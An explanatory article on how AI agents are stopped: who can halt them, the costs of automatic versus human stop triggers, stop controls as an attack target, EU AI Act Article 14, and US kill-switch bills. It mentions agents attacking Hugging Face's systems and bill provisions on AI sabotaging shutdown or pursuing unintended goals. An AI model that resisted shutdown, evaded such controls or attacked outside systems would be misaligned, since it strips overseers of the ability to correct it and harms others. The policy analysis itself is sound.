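q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a year of monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, and after 30 such drills it could be as high as 9.5%. Frequent automated drills are therefore more informative than an elaborate annual exercise, although only the annual exercise tests whether people make the decision in time. These figures hold only if the system stays the same, so the company has to restart the count whenever it gives the agent a new tool or supplier.

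## Who may order a stop

A drill tests little if nobody has decided who may order a real stop. IT Brew raises this question for AI built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might give the order. For most agents, no single party controls everything that has to stop.

| Who | What they can stop in the case of the purchasing agent | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
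| Model provider | The model's output, for one customer or for all | The harness, the tokens and the queued payment |
| Deploying company | The harness, the gateway and the signing key in its own module | Orders that suppliers have already accepted |
| Credential issuer | Renewals, and current tokens wherever services check for revocation | Anything that doesn't need its tokens |
| Supplier or payment service | Requests to its own systems | The agent's dealings with everyone else |
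| The state | Whatever it can legally order the others to stop | Companies outside its jurisdiction |

The party that notices a problem often can't end it. The model provider could cut the agent off at 10:01 but can't know that the parts are wrong. A supplier may find the orders strange but can refuse only those sent to it. Perez notes that in the July incident, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible.

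The state usually has to act through a company, and its order can only be as precise as the company's controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages until 1 July. Agents that relied on those models presumably lost access too, including those that had caused no problems.

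Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents. They found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible, agents mostly lacked the technical means, while in cases of economic or informational harm, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional. The 80% probably exaggerates the problem, because a system stopped early is less likely to cause an incident worth reporting.

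### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

Even a simple stop that anyone may use can fail, either because nobody uses it in time or because somebody uses it without cause. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the steps halt at once.

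A company can let an automatic rule stop its agent, leave the decision to one person, or require two people to agree. Suppose the purchasing company's monitor raises 50 alarms a year, of which five are genuine. In each genuine case, the agent places a wrong €500 order every minute from 10:00, and the monitor raises the alarm at 10:04. The rule triggers a stop immediately, one officer orders it at 10:06, and two officers agree on it by 10:10. The gateway then takes up to 35 seconds to carry out the stop. Each officer misjudges one alarm in ten, and if the officers dismiss a genuine alarm, the agent continues until 10:34.

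| | Automatic rule | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine alarms that lead to a prompt stop | 5 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 | 4.05 of 5 |
| False alarms that lead to a stop | 45 of 45 | 4.5 of 45 | 0.45 of 45 |
| Wrong orders per year | €12,500 | €24,500 | €38,900 |
| Total cost if each stop costs €100 | **€17,500** | €25,400 | €39,350 |
| Total cost if each stop costs €2,000 | €112,500 | **€42,500** | €47,900 |
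| Total cost if each stop costs €20,000 | €1,012,500 | €204,500 | **€128,900** |

The best trigger depends on what a stop costs. With these figures, the automatic rule is cheapest if a stop costs less than about €290, and requiring two people is cheapest above €3,200. In the earlier examples, suspending the signing key cost €100 and destroying it cost €2,000. Losing the agent's whole memory could easily cost €20,000.

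The figures are invented, and they assume that the officers make independent mistakes, which makes the two-person rule look better than it is. Two officers who look at the same misleading dashboard will often make the same mistake.

### The stop as a target

An outsider can also use a company's stop controls against it. Suppose a hospital's agents schedule scans and reorder medicines, and any administrator can halt all of them. An intruder who steals one administrator's account can then disrupt the whole hospital without tampering with any agent. If an automatic rule halts the agents after every alert, a forged alert can cause the same disruption.

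If an intruder stops a bank's fraud-screening agents, the damage depends on how the bank handles unscreened payments. If it holds them, customers can't send money. If it lets them through, it loses this defence against fraud.

In a system that fails closed, an attacker who overloads the service that approves requests can stop every agent that depends on it, even without an account. Overloading the issuer of short leases has the same effect.

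One central control can do a lot of damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. The accident did not involve AI agents, but a switch that could stop every agent in many companies would concentrate power in a similar way.

Several precautions make abuse harder:

- The gateway accepts stop orders only with a valid signature. This keeps out forged alerts, but not a genuine alert from a monitor that somebody has fed false data.
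- Administrators use a separate account for stops, protected by a physical security key.
- One administrator can stop one agent or one department's agents, while stopping all of them takes two.
- Every stop immediately notifies the other administrators, who can check whether it was justified.

The third precaution helps a great deal if thefts are independent. If each of five administrators' accounts has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, an intruder has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one account but only a 0.1% chance of getting at least two.

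Companies also have to protect the command that lifts a stop. Otherwise, an intruder who benefits from a misbehaving agent can switch it back on. A sensible rule lets one person stop an agent but requires two to agree to restart it.

### Why irreversible stops need more approval

If a control is easy to use, somebody will eventually use it by mistake or on purpose to cause harm. The company should therefore be able to undo its effect quickly, and should require more people for a stop that it can't undo. The purchasing company could divide authority like this:

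| Stop | Who can order it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one agent's orders | An automatic rule or any employee on duty | One officer |
| Suspend the signing key | One officer, or a rule for severe alarms | Two officers |
| Stop every agent in the company | Two officers | Two officers |
| Destroy the memory key | Three people | Nobody |

Requiring a second officer's approval delays the stop. In the example, the agent places four more wrong orders, worth €2,000, during the wait. On a Saturday night, the second officer may not answer at all.

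This is a good argument against requiring two people for a suspension. It is a much weaker argument against requiring two people to destroy a key, because the company can suspend the key first. If a rule suspends the signing key at 10:04, three people can spend the afternoon discussing whether to destroy it, and the agent can't sign a payment in the meantime.

If an intruder is about to take over the hardware module, the officer may still have to act alone to erase the signing key. The company can approve such exceptions in advance and review each use afterwards. It should keep the list of exceptions short, since an intruder could exploit any of them.

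A stop can also harm the people who depend on an agent in ways that restarting it doesn't undo. The hospital can restart its medicine agent in a minute, but a patient may already have missed a dose. Before the hospital lets a rule halt that agent, it needs staff who can take over the orders by hand.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state (Article 14(4)(e)). Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the deployer has to decide who may stop the system.

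Article 14 and the Act's logging duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency, so Article 14 will apply to some agents in banks and hospitals.

Perez criticises the provision for leaving hard questions open, such as when somebody may stop the system, what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Even the meaning of "halt" is unclear for an agent. If the purchasing agent's harness has stopped but 40 brake pads are still reserved, the company could argue that the agent has halted or that it hasn't. The provision also sets no limit on how long a stop may take.

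The Act requires confirmation by two people in one situation, but for acting on a system's output rather than stopping the system. A deployer of remote biometric identification generally can't act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

Other countries' rules are no more complete. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

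### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. A print dated 13 July sets out the details of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026):

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Systems | Those whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
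| Companies | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Capability | Stop the model's output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
| Reporting | Tell the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) about a covered incident within 15 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders |

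The department would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. The purchasing company wouldn't meet the revenue test, but its model provider might.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident. One kind is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Others require no damage, such as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. An order would work as follows:

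1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order, saves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where practicable and confirms that it has complied.
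4. The department verifies this, for instance by inspecting the site, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, within 60 days.

The request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, so a company may have to wait up to a week for the department's answer. Defying the order in the meantime would be expensive. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, and the maximum fine is almost 15 times that.

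The bill partly follows the principle that easy stops should be reversible. One official can order a stop quickly, and the company must keep everything it needs to restart. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that DHS would get no direct access to companies' servers, so an intruder at the department couldn't switch off a model directly. A forged order might still work, and the bill doesn't explain how a company should check that an order is genuine. It also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

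It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face attack began during a test with an unreleased model. DHS could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer part of a test. But the bill's revenue test counts only income from a system the company offers to others, and an unreleased model has no such income.

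### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters of the bill argue that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. According to one statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

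In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and that misuse or unforeseen problems are far more likely. He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require instead of competing on safety.

His point about speed is convincing for emergency orders. An agent can do a lot of damage while three government bodies consult, and in July OpenAI itself took days to find out that its agents were responsible. But his point doesn't apply to the duty to maintain a working switch, which the company could use on its own initiative.

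The risk of misuse exists even without the bill. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it issued the June directive to Anthropic. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least define an incident and provide for a report to Congress and a court review, but it wouldn't stop an administration from using export controls again.

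Perez would go further and require every party that can halt part of an agentic system to keep that ability. He would also let the state order emergency stops at the infrastructure that agents run on, and give supervisory authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails. Spreading the duty across these parties fits the way agents work better than placing it on model companies alone, but each additional way to stop an agent is another target for intruders. The proposal is academic, and no legislature has adopted it.

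The House bill hasn't moved far either. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* reports that it had 12 cosponsors on 23 October, ten Democrats and two Republicans. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, somebody will have to introduce it again.

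### The Senate's emergency button and other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in September 2026. His AI Emergency Button Act would make developers of advanced models install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block.

Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked Kennedy's bill to mandate AI kill switches. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul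 Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy considers his bill imperfect but necessary.

Paul's objection blocked only the fast procedure, so the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way. His concern about scope is fair, and the House bill's cost and revenue thresholds could address it. Leaving the decision to companies removes the danger of political misuse, but it doesn't help if a company hesitates because a stop would cost it money.

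Two other proposals would give the government powers over AI development or release. Under the Frontier Act, also in the House, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Blocking a model's release doesn't stop agents already running on other models.

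### What revocation does in law

Even after a company stops an agent's access, it may still have to pay for what the agent ordered. The law of agency deals with a similar problem for people. An agent there is a person who acts for another, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts.

Software isn't a legal person, so these rules apply to AI agents at most by analogy. But a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

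Revocation applies only to the future. If a human buyer orders parts at 10:03 within the authority the company gave, and the company withdraws that authority at 10:06, the order still binds the company. The company can try to cancel under the contract, but it can't claim that the buyer had no authority.

An agent's acts after revocation can also bind the company, under what lawyers call apparent authority, if the other side has no reason to know of the revocation. In the English case *Summers v Solomon* (1857), a shop owner had regularly paid for jewellery that his manager ordered from a dealer. The manager left, ordered more in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because he hadn't told the dealer that the manager had left. Similarly, under US law, apparent authority ends when the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

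German law has a rule that is an even closer analogy to tokens. If an agent shows a business partner a written power of attorney, the authority generally remains effective towards that partner until the agent returns the document or the principal has it declared void. The rule doesn't protect a partner who knew, or should have known, that the authority had ended. Tokens are harder to take back than a paper document because a company can't be sure of recovering every copy.

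Suppose the officer revokes the purchasing agent's authority at 10:06 and tells the supplier at 10:15:

| Order placed at | Is the company likely to be bound? |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | Yes, if the order was within the agent's authority |
| 10:10 | Quite possibly, because the supplier didn't know |
| 10:20 | Probably not, because the supplier knew |

The officer must therefore inform the company's business partners as well as its gateways. It's unclear whether an automatic revocation notice counts if it reaches a supplier's server but no employee reads it. The company can avoid that argument by agreeing in its contracts that such a notice takes effect on receipt, and that suppliers must check a token's status before accepting orders above a set amount.

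*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. It proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry would tie each AI system to one or more legal persons. Software would check the agent's actions in real time against machine-readable contracts and laws.

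If suppliers had to check this registry before accepting an order, a revocation could block the order and inform the supplier at the same time. That would largely close the gap between 10:06 and 10:15. But AULA is only a proposal, and the paper lists several unresolved problems, including empirical testing, control of the registry and the treatment of participants outside the system. An intruder who could change a shared registry could also withdraw the authority of many companies' agents at once.
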